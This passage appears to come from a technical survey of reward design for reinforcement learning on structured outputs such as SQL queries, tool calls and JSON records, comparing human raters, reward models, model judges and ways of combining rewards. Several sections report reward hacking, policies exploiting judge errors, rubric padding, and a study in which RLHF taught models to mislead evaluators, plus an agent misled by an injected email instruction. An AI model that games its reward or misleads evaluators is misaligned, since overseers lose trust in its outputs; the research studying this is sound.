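Suppose 20% of raters notice that a query uses `MAX` where it needs `SUM`, and the rest choose at random. The correct query wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model can still learn to score it higher, by 0.41. Now suppose the wrong query has neater formatting, and three-quarters of the raters who miss the error choose it for that reason, while the other quarter choose the correct query. The correct query then wins 40% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.41 lower. Collecting more choices from similar raters would only strengthen the evidence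 for the wrong ranking. In a GRPO group with two copies of each query, the wrong ones would get an advantage of 1 and the correct ones −1.

Wang and colleagues' data contains a milder version of this problem. A reward model trained only on their code comparisons ranked 94.0% of pairs correctly on one benchmark when the better response was also longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2%, close to chance, when the worse response was. On the coding questions of a second benchmark, JudgeBench, the same model scored 54.8%, while one trained on comparisons of science and engineering answers scored 66.7%. These percentages are consistent with only 42 coding pairs, in which case the gap would be about five pairs.

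The raters may have noticed the errors. Their instructions were to consider comments and coding style as well as the usual criteria, while the coding benchmarks measure only correctness. A developer who wants a reward for correctness should therefore ask raters about it separately.

### Reward models for tool calls and code

Agarwal and colleagues tested reward models on 1,500 pairs of a correct and an incorrect tool call. The most common errors were a wrong parameter value (650 pairs), a wrong function (403) and a wrong number of calls (245). Only 124 pairs had a missing required parameter, a wrong type, an unexpected parameter or a bad format, all errors that a schema check could catch. Most general reward models, trained on preferences about ordinary text, did poorly on the test.

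On a harder set of 2,983 pairs from Li and colleagues, the best existing reward model that outputs a single score was correct 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on tasks with several turns was 61.2%, and an error rate of almost 40% would make it a weak reward for long tasks.

Both teams trained specialised reward models without asking people to compare tool calls. Agarwal and colleagues used 180,000 examples, treating the reference call as correct and any different call as wrong. Using their largest reward model to pick the best of 32 attempts by a small Qwen model raised average accuracy on five tests from 39.5% to 64.4%. On multi-turn tasks, the same procedure slightly lowered the accuracy of all four xLAM models they report. A reward model trained this way also has the same faults as exact matching, since it learns to treat equivalent calls as wrong.

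Reward models for code have a similar weakness outside familiar tasks. *Themis* (2026) reports that most of them do poorly on code that doesn't resemble programming contests, and that training on varied preferences about several criteria helps. In *Scoring Verifiers* (2025), strong language models that wrote their own test cases beat reward models on most measures of correctness, but a language model similar in size to the reward models had trouble ranking incorrect solutions by quality. A reward model may therefore be more useful for giving partial credit than for deciding whether code works.

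### How reliably people judge structured outputs

Agreement between human raters on structured outputs varies widely. Two assessors of Han and colleagues' explanation graphs had a kappa of only 0.18. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.897 for code, but they first kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed strongly, so the figure does not measure how often programmers agree.

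Detailed instructions seem to help annotators agree. In *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), a second annotator wrote new queries for 50 medical questions without seeing the originals. The two versions matched for 92% of the questions, or 98% counting near misses. Annotators also wrote rubrics and agreed on 91% of the individual criteria (kappa 0.82) and 94% of the overall pass or fail decisions.

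Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, though. The BIRD benchmark used two independent annotators followed by an expert review, but Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, still found errors in 52.8% of a set of 498 BIRD questions. They also found errors in 62.8% of 121 questions from a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. An earlier audit of the same BIRD set found errors in 32.3%. Part of the difference may be that Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions as errors.

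When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD development questions in their audit, the scores of 16 systems changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. Differences of a point or two between execution rewards on BIRD could therefore reflect errors in the benchmark.

A language model searched for the errors by running a series of small test queries and writing a report on each question. Experts then reviewed everything it flagged and confirmed 83% of the BIRD examples. The model also caught 85.7% of the errors from the earlier audit. The experts saw the model's reasons before deciding, which may have influenced them.

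Breaking a query into parts can help people as well as the policy. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) compared several ways of writing questions and matching queries. People writing by hand produced simple queries, 5.15% of which didn't match the question. When people revised more complex queries drafted by a language model, 18.73% still failed to run. Queries and questions matched best when people used a tool that explained the query step by step and linked each step to the question.

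### What to ask people and what to leave to programs

Human feedback is most useful when the right answer depends on what the user meant. Lawrence and Riezler's map questions contain phrases such as "near" and "in walking distance", which have no exact definition in the database. An execution reward can't determine what these phrases mean, because it relies on a reference query that already contains one person's interpretation. People can also judge whether an email has the right tone or whether code is easy to maintain.

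Programs are more reliable than human raters for checking types, counting rows and finding duplicates, and a persuasive wrong answer is less likely to pass their checks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to convince evaluators even when the answer was wrong. When the reward required code to pass every unit test, the effect was much weaker, and the evaluators' confidence was a better guide to correctness.

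A developer can run the automatic checks first and show people only the outputs that pass, along with plain-language descriptions of them or the results of running them on a small database. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected 4,700 votes on code in an environment that could run it. For rating the parts of an output separately, *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) offers a careful procedure. Five annotators practised together on ten examples, then independently checked 250 others against a checklist, without seeing the results of the automatic checks.

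Two errors from Jin and Zhu's audit illustrate how the work might be divided between human reviewers and programs. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column that also counted kindergarten. The query runs and returns a plausible school, so finding the mistake takes someone who knows what "K-12" means. In the other, an annotator swapped latitude and longitude, which moved a weather search from the Persian Gulf to Ukraine. A reviewer can easily miss two numbers in the wrong order, but a program that plots the point on a map would make the mistake obvious.

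## Using a language model as the judge

A person may need a minute to compare a free-text field with its source, and a GRPO run can require tens of thousands of scores. A model judge can make these comparisons instead, and unlike a reward model, it doesn't need to be trained on preferences.

### From rubric to reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical procedure:

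1. Each training prompt comes with its own rubric, in which every criterion has a weight. Positive weights mark things the output should do, and negative weights mark things it should avoid.
2. The judge receives the prompt, the output and the rubric. For each criterion, it returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false.
3. A program adds up the verdicts.

If w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 when the judge finds that the criterion holds, the reward is

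$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the receipt record has a `purpose` field, and the employee's note reads "coffee with the printer's rep about the March brochure". The rubric gives 3 points for naming the person and 2 for the topic, and subtracts 5 for any detail that isn't in the note.

| Purpose field | Full rubric | Without the negative criterion |
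|---|---|---|
| Coffee with the printer's rep about the March brochure | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee with the printer's rep about the March brochure, which went over budget | 0.5 | 1 |
| Business coffee | 0.5 | 0 |

All three answers pass a schema check because each is a piece of text. The judge can tell them apart only if the rubric covers the difference. Without the negative criterion, GRPO reinforces the answer that invents a budget problem as strongly as the correct one.

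A judge can give one overall score or a separate verdict on each item in a checklist. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trained a 7B model to follow instructions, found that the checklist worked better than the overall score when the judge was less reliable. Mistakes on separate items can partly cancel out.

### Programs for form, a judge for content

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* divides the scoring between programs and a judge. The paper deals with agents that have strayed from their task, for example because an email they read contained a malicious instruction. A small model works backwards through the agent's steps. It decides whether each step fits the task, lists the operations that changed data, names the applications involved and assesses whether the changes can be reversed. It then either rolls the agent back or calls a person.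 Every response consists of a reasoning block and a JSON answer.

The reward has nine terms, and programs compute eight of them. Three cover the tags around the two blocks, two cover length, and the others check that the JSON parses, has the right keys and contains allowed values.

The ninth term comes from a 14B judge that stays fixed during training. Its instructions are to ignore formatting and score the content. An answer that is concrete, grounded in the prompt and correct gets 1, a generic but not wrong answer gets 0.5, and an empty, invented or contradictory one gets 0. Each task also has its own short rubric. For example, a list of operations must include only those that occur in the step and leave out failed attempts to change data.

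Under the rubrics, the judge must also check that no application appears twice and that no operation is listed as both reversible and irreversible, although a program could check both exactly.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* reports that training raised the judge's average score on 100 new prompts from 0.71 to 0.90 for a 2B Granite model and from 0.47 to 0.66 for a 1.5B Qwen model. Because the same judge supplied the reward, these gains are weak evidence of better content. Granite's score for assessing reversibility rose only from 0.72 to 0.78, and the paper acknowledges that a general-purpose judge may miss invented ways of undoing an operation. Granite's reasoning also grew longer, which the paper attributes to the judge scoring richer explanations higher.

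A test on 40 tasks gives more independent evidence. When an injected instruction misled the agent, the trained Granite model restored task completion to 27.5%, compared with zero for the untrained model and 35.3% when nothing went wrong. But the judge was part of every training run, so how much it contributed is unknown.

### Training with and without a judge

Two other projects did train models with and without a judge. In *VerIF* (2025), code checked the exact constraints in an instruction, such as a word limit, and a judge checked the rest. Training without the judge gave much worse results, probably because the code left about 78% of the constraints unchecked. The reward rose faster with the judge alone than with code alone, but *VerIF* suggests that the judge may simply have been easier to exploit.

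*Agent World Model* (2026) is closer to structured outputs because it trains agents to call tools that change a database. One reward came from a judge that read the record of the agent's actions, and another came from code that compared the database before and after those actions and checked the final answer. The table gives scores on the tool-use test BFCL and on first attempts at τ², a test with simulated customers.

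| Model size | BFCL, judge | BFCL, code | τ², judge | τ², code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 51.92 | 55.66 | 15.65 | 14.93 |
| 8B | 55.46 | 60.00 | 26.44 | 29.59 |
| 14B | 65.44 | 65.04 | 31.03 | 29.50 |

The paper calls the judge alone the weakest option, but its figures are mixed. With two further measures included, the judge did better than code checks in 8 of 12 comparisons. A code check can mark a correct run as failed when the simulated environment has a fault, which a judge may recognise. The paper reports the best results from a combination in which the judge also sees what changed in the database.

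Even with that information, judges were inconsistent. Three models each scored the same 100 runs five times, and their verdicts flipped 9.2%, 18.0% and 23.7% of the time. In GRPO, this noise gives equally good outputs different rewards. If a judge wrongly fails 10% of correct outputs at random, about a third of groups of four correct outputs will contain at least one that the judge failed, and the update will push the policy away from it.

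### How accurate judges are on SQL

In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) compared four judges with the researchers' own labels on 200 random questions and 234 harder ones. The harder questions came mainly from those that GPT-4o-mini, the pipeline's existing judge, had flagged, which puts it at a disadvantage on that set. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa.

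| Judge | Harder set | Random set | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, self-hosted | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

On the harder set, GPT-4o-mini rejected 77% of the correct queries, mostly for the same reason. The valid codes in one column were A to E and z, but when E or z appeared in the results, the judge treated only A to D as valid and marked the query wrong for including the others. When Liu and colleagues hid the results, agreement rose to 0.37, but the share of wrong queries that the judge accepted also rose, from 14% to 60%. Three other changes to the prompt also made the judge reject fewer correct queries but accept more wrong ones.

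A judge's price was a poor predictor of its quality. One training pass over 4,000 prompts, with eight outputs per prompt, takes 32,000 scores. At these rates, that costs about $3 with Qwen and $960 with Opus.

Adding judges helped only when all of them were good. Requiring both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini to flag a query gave a kappa of 0.57, lower than GPT-5.4-mini achieved alone. The three stronger judges all agreed on 90% of the harder set, where their kappa was 0.79. People could review the rest.

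Judging is easier when the judge can see the correct result. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), a judge that saw the reference query's result table agreed with human reviewers on 231 of 235 questions, though the reviewers were checking the judge's verdicts, which may have raised agreement. In all four errors, the judge accepted a wrong result, so it missed about 5% of the wrong results in the test. But when a reference result is available, a program can do most of the checking, and the judge mainly helps by recognizing harmless differences in presentation.

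### Tool calls and the pull of a reference

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with a program that had access to the correct tool calls. The judges scored the choice of tools, the parameters, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. On hard requests without a reference, all six averaged between 78% and 80% agreement with the program, although the judges ranged from a 20B open model to frontier systems.

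The prompt may explain much of this similarity, since it made full marks the default. A judge that always gave full marks would agree with the program only when the calls were correct. Agreement did depend mostly on which model wrote the calls, ranging from about 71% for the weakest to 84% for one of the strongest. Lowering the default to 0.5 raised agreement by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models and by at most one point for the others. Verma and colleagues didn't use the judges' scores for training, but a judge that gives nearly every output full marks would leave many GRPO groups without a training signal.

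In one test, a detailed rubric for each aspect raised agreement by 5 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt, but in another it slightly lowered agreement on hard requests. Letting the judge reason before answering made almost no difference. Showing the judge the correct calls helped some models but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 points, mainly because that model penalised harmless changes in order.

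*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) found a related problem with individual argument values. Seven judges were less likely to accept a correct value if nothing in their input specified it. They were also less likely to accept correct default values, even when the tool's description stated the default. If the user asks for the weather in Paris and the tool's default unit is Celsius, a call with `unit=C` is correct, but a judge may reject it because the user never mentioned a unit. Judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation.

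In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues placed the source of the correct value past the point where the judge's input was cut off, and left a wrong value visible. The share of cases in which a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one fell from at least 92% to between 40% and 49%. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to copy whatever value the judge could see.

To fix this, the researchers had a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value and its source, without seeing the proposed value. Given this note, the judges ranked at least 98% of pairs correctly. But the judges also follow the note when it is wrong. When the researchers replaced the right value in the note with a wrong one from a real model's call, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points.

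### When the policy learns the judge's mistakes

These tests measure judges on fixed outputs. In training, the policy changes its outputs in response to the judge, and the judge's errors can become more common. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a 7B Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with one of two judges. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers on the same rubrics but did not affect training.

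At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Rejected credits, medical | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

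With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, the training and panel scores rose together, and the HealthBench score ended at 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, but larger policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge showed the same pattern.

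Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or an answer on the right general topic.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They generated answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the weak judge's score didn't indicate when to stop.

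The rubrics caused a second problem, which a stronger judge didn't solve. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to penalising errors or unwanted content. The invented budget problem in the `purpose` field would get full marks for the same reason.

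Structured outputs leave less room for this kind of padding. A policy can't add a disclaimer to a date, and a program can reject extra fields. Free-text fields and lists with no fixed length can still be padded, and the longer reasoning in the drift experiment looks like a mild case. The judge's mistakes carry over to structured outputs more directly than padding does. A judge that matches on topic might accept the reversed triple (cancer; causes; smoking), and one that gives credit for half a criterion might pass a `purpose` field that names the person but not the topic. Splitting that criterion in two, as the example rubric does, removes the opportunity for the second mistake.

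### Which parts to give a judge

A judge is most useful for text whose correctness depends on meaning, such as a summary, reason or description that the source should support. *DTScribe* (2026) suggests that models are better at checking whether a text supports a statement than at rating the statement's quality on several criteria. Adding such a check to its extraction pipeline raised average accuracy by about 2% but increased processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds. The check ran when the system was in use, so the experiment doesn't show what the same judge would add as a reward.

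Judges can also compare short values that differ in wording. *From archive to resource* (2026) uses a judge to grade extracted study details against curated ones as correct, partially correct or incorrect. "Oral" is partially correct when the curated value is "Oral Gavage", which means delivery by a tube into the stomach. The paper counts partial matches as correct in its evaluation, but a reward that did so would not train the policy to be specific.

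A program should check anything that an exact rule can decide. In *Agents of Diffusion*, Khanal, Ranade and colleagues (2026) use a judge to check whether a JSON record has all its required fields, but a validator can check this faster and without error. Their judge only guides changes to a prompt, but in training, the policy can exploit any mistake the judge makes on such a check. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends enforcing exact rules in code and giving no credit from the judge to an output that breaks them.

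For the receipt, code would therefore check the fields, the types and the date format, and compare the total with a reference if there is one. The judge would receive only the `purpose` field and the employee's full note. A judge can also check the references before training. Liu and colleagues ran their four judges on 106 financial questions from the BIRD benchmark and confirmed errors in 27 of the reference queries, including one that returned the youngest person when the question asked for the oldest. Qwen alone flagged 85% of the faulty queries. People can review each flag before changing a reference, so a false alarm at this stage takes a few minutes of their time and does not affect the policy.

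## Combining several signals into one update

The receipt record can easily end up with three scores. A validator checks its form, a comparison with the reference checks the total, and a judge scores the `purpose` field. GRPO needs one advantage for each output, so a developer has to decide how to merge the scores, and at what point in the calculation:

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. GRPO then normalises the total within the group.
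- Gating counts a secondary score only if a more important score is high enough.
- Separate normalisation turns each score into its own advantage and adds the advantages.

Developers often combine these, for example by gating a score and then adding it to the others.

### Weighted sums and a dominant term

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares two simple ways to combine yes-or-no checks. An all-pass reward gives credit only when every check passes, while a pass-rate reward is the share of checks that pass. Under the pass rate, an output that passes two checks scores higher than one that passes one, but a record with the right total and a vague purpose scores the same as one with the wrong total and a precise purpose. Giving the total check more weight can break that tie in favour of the record with the right total.

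The secondary checks may be unreliable, so the weight on correctness should be large enough that they can't overrule it. The SQL reward that Nair and colleagues propose gives the result at least half of the weight, so a wrong query can at best tie with a correct one. The same reasoning applies to other structured outputs. Let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let each secondary score s lie between 0 and 1:

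$$R = \alpha c + \sum_k \beta_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k \beta_k \le 1 - \alpha$$

A correct output scores at least α and a wrong one at most 1 − α. If α is above 0.5, a correct output always scores higher than a wrong one, regardless of the other checks. With α at 0.6, for example, correct outputs score at least 0.6 and wrong ones at most 0.4.

The argument holds only if c is a yes-or-no measure of correctness. If c is instead the F1 score of a record's fields, and α is still 0.6, a record with an F1 of 0.8 that fails all the other checks scores 0.48, while one with an F1 of 0.3 that passes them all scores 0.58.

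Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the order of the outputs, and GRPO's advantages also depend on the gaps between their rewards. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct output can receive a negative advantage when other rewards are added to the sum. For example, a group with α at 0.6 might contain two correct outputs that pass all the secondary checks, a third correct output that fails them all, and a wrong output that passes them all. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the advantages are 0.96, 0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. The update makes the third output less probable even though it is correct and ranks above the wrong one.

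The protection is weakest when every output is correct, because the dominant term is then the same for all of them and cancels out. Suppose four SQL queries return the right result and a detector with a weight of 0.25 flags one of them for an unnecessary join. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the flagged query has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had returned a wrong result, even if the flag was a false alarm.

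Nair and colleagues calculate that false alarms reduce the reward for correct queries only slightly on average. For each detector, the average reduction is at most its weight, times the share of queries it flags, times the share of those flags that are false. A detector with a weight of 0.25 that flags 10% of queries, half of them wrongly, lowers the average reward by at most 0.0125. But this is the reduction before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges small differences. Dr. GRPO skips that division and would give the flagged query an advantage of only −0.19. As another safeguard, Nair and colleagues suggest setting each detector's weight in proportion to its precision.

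### Normalising each reward first

Adding rewards before normalising them can also hide how much better one output is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two yes-or-no rewards and groups of two outputs. One group has total rewards of 0 and 1, and another has 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71 (or −1 and 1 with the population standard deviation). The output that earns both rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than the one that earns a single reward.

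Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

The output that earns one reward still has an advantage of 0.71, but the output that earns both now has 1.41. A last step subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

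GDPO doesn't break every tie. In another of the paper's examples, three outputs each have a total reward of 1, because two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would not, but with equal weights, its advantages for the two rewards add up to zero for each output. They are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second.

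For tool calling, Liu and colleagues used the *ToolRL* training data and rewards, which are 0 or 1 for format and −3 to 3 for correctness. They trained two Qwen models for 100 steps with four outputs per prompt. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. Accuracy is the mean of three parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. No model reached 5% on one of these parts, which consists of multi-turn tasks.

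| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B correct format | 3B accuracy | 3B correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 17.88 | 4.74 | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger. These gains are modest, but they are more credible than most of the comparisons between rewards because each method was run five times.

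Separate normalisation also gives format more weight relative to correctness. In the plain sum, correctness has six times the range of format, whereas GDPO puts both on the same scale. The extra weight on format may explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it, because accuracy fell when Qian and colleagues shrank the correctness range to −1 to 1 and kept ordinary GRPO.

The version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but it never learned the format. The wide range of the correctness reward may again be the cause, because without the division, a group whose outputs differ only in format produces much smaller advantages than a group with large differences in correctness.

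### When a rare success outranks a correct answer

Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. The extra distinctions help only if they rank the outputs correctly, and normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can rank them incorrectly.

Suppose a group has eight outputs, four of them correct. A secondary check looks for a `purpose` field that names a person, and only one output, an incorrect one, passes it. The table compares GDPO with equal weights (before the batch step) to GRPO on a sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

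| Output | Correctness advantage | Secondary advantage | GDPO total | GRPO on weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fails the check (4 outputs) | 1.00 | −0.38 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, passes the check (1 output) | −1.00 | 2.65 | 1.65 | 0.18 |
| Wrong, fails the check (3 outputs) | −1.00 | −0.38 | −1.38 | −1.26 |

GDPO reinforces the wrong output more than twice as strongly as the correct ones. The batch step can't fix this, because it shifts and scales the advantage of every output in the group in the same way. The weighted sum ranks the outputs correctly, although the wrong one still gets a small positive advantage.

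The reversal happens because normalisation magnifies rare successes. If a share q of the outputs earns a yes-or-no reward, the gap between the advantages of those that earn it and those that don't is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

After separate normalisation, the gap between the scores for passing and failing a check is 2 when half of the outputs pass and 3.02 when one in eight does. In groups of eight, a developer can prevent incorrect outputs from outscoring correct ones by giving correctness at least 1.52 times the weight of the secondary check. The required ratio grows with the group size G as G / (2√(G − 1)), so it is about 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4 for groups of 64. With several secondary checks, the weight on correctness has to exceed this ratio times the sum of their weights. Correctness can therefore still dominate after separate normalisation, but α = 0.6 is no longer enough.

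*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) calls such a reversal "advantage priority inversion". It reports that the problem is worse in PPO, where each token has its own advantage. Two rewards can give an output advantages of the same sign overall but give some of its tokens advantages of opposite signs.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of training logs, records four attempts to normalise rewards separately, none of which beat a baseline with a single gated score. It attributes two of these results to the other rewards diluting the main signal. Of the other two runs, one crashed or became unstable and the other ran out of memory, so the logs are only limited evidence against the method itself.

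Dilution may also be a problem in EAGER, the event-extraction system with six rewards. Adjali and colleagues normalise each reward separately to avoid choosing weights by hand, but this in effect weights the rewards equally, so extraction accuracy has no more influence than the count of predicted events.

### Setting priorities with weights or gates

With GDPO, a developer can prioritize some rewards over others in two ways. They can multiply each reward's advantage by a weight before adding the advantages together, or grant an easy reward only when the output also earns a harder one. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens.

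Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. A 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell before recovering later. For a 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

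The gate gives the length reward only to correct answers. On AIME, with both weights at 1, the 7B model's results in percent were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, gated length | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, gated length | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Without the gate, training with either method lowered the model's accuracy. GDPO with the gate was the only version that beat the untrained model, and it still cut the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 12.3%. With the gate, changing the weight also had a steadier effect.

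A gate also removes the ranking reversal. In the group of eight, the wrong output would lose its credit for the `purpose` field. Every output would then score zero on the secondary check, leaving advantages of 1 for the correct outputs and −1 for the wrong ones. More generally, a wrong output gets the lowest possible score on both rewards, so it can't outrank a correct one with any positive weights.

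Gating and separate normalisation seem to work well together in another setting. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The models earned two small rewards, one for sending several queries at once and one for noting the answer among the search results, only if the final answer shared at least one word with the reference. With the same rewards, GDPO beat GRPO on all four models, by 1.9 to 4.2 points on average over seven tests. Under GRPO, the reward for sending several queries rose quickly while the answers improved more slowly.

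However, a gate discards information about outputs that fail. If a policy gets every total wrong, it learns nothing from a gated reward for the `purpose` field, even when some of its descriptions are much better than others. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation* therefore proposes a softer rule meant to keep such differences without letting them overturn the main reward. *CONCUR* (2026) starts from an existing gate and enforces the gate's priority between any two outputs in a group. The Pareto method avoids some trade-offs by learning from comparisons in which the checks establish that one output improves on another. It assigns no preference when each output is better on a different check.

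### Which tokens receive the credit

In their basic form, all these methods still give every token in an output the same advantage, which is a problem when the rewards concern different parts of the output. *TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that write SQL without first seeing the database's structure. The model explores the database, proposes the tables and columns it needs, writes and tests a query, and submits the final version.

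The main reward is 1 for a query that returns the correct result, 0.2 for one that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 for one that fails to run. Following the procedure adds 0.1. A second reward, for the proposal, is 1 only if the proposed tables and columns exactly match those in the reference query and the final result is correct.

Jian and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward. The main advantage applies to every token that the model writes, but the proposal's advantage applies only to tokens up to and including the last proposal. The training loss adds the two parts:

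$$L = L_{\text{full}} + \lambda L_{\text{schema}}$$

Suppose four attempts all follow the procedure and return the right result, but only one proposes exactly the right columns. If the program adds the proposal reward to the main reward with a weight of 0.25, the totals are 1.35, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1. The three attempts with imperfect proposals get an advantage of −0.58 on every token, so the update makes their correct queries less probable. If the program keeps the two rewards separate, the main rewards are equal and produce no update, and the proposal reward affects only the exploration and proposal tokens.

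The accuracies on BIRD's development questions were:

| Proposal reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9 |
| Added to the main reward, weight 0.25 | 58.7 |
| Separate part, λ = 0.125 | 64.0 |
| Separate part, λ = 0.25 | 64.5 |
| Separate part, λ = 0.375 | 54.2 |

Adding the proposal reward to the total made the model worse, even though no wrong query could outrank a correct one. Applying the same reward only to the relevant tokens improved the model. The paper's headline gain of 9.9% compares this version with the one that added the reward to the total. Compared with training without a proposal reward, the gain is 3.6 points, or 5.9%.

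The separate part is sensitive to its weight, λ. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.375 lowered the score by more than ten points because the model kept exploring instead of writing the query. Restricting the credit to certain tokens doesn't replace the gate either. Rewarding the proposal regardless of the final result gave an accuracy of only 52.7%, and the model took more turns. A graded version of the gated reward reached 64.0%, so the gate mattered far more than partial credit. Jian and colleagues repeated some tests with four random seeds but used the same trained model each time, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

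Assigning credit separately is easy here because the proposal marks a clear boundary. Marks on the parts of a query can narrow the credit to single tokens, but people have to supply them. Monsefi and colleagues instead derive token weights from the policy's own predictions. Their method, DACA-GRPO, is for diffusion models, which start from a fully masked output and fill in a few tokens at each step.

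At every step, such a model also predicts the tokens that are still masked. The program measures how much each step raises the probability of the tokens that the model eventually chooses for those positions. Filling in `"total":`, for example, may make the number after it much easier to predict. The program normalises this increase across the outputs in the group to get a progress score δ, and adjusts the advantage A of each token filled in at that step:

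$$\tilde{A} = A\,(1 + \lambda \delta)$$

With λ at 0.1 and six outputs per group, the multiplier stays between about 0.8 and 1.2. The second component of DACA-GRPO improves the estimate of an output's probability, which is separate from assigning credit. It masks only part of the output at a time, so the model predicts each token with most of the others visible.

The table shows what each component added on the harder JSON test that Monsefi and colleagues built, measured by the percentage of outputs that fit the schema. The third base method is also called GDPO but is an unrelated algorithm for diffusion models.

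| Base method | Alone | With token weights | With better probability estimate | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffu-GRPO | 69.44 | 73.96 | 79.20 | 81.10 |
| wd1 | 72.57 | 76.04 | 85.71 | 85.18 |
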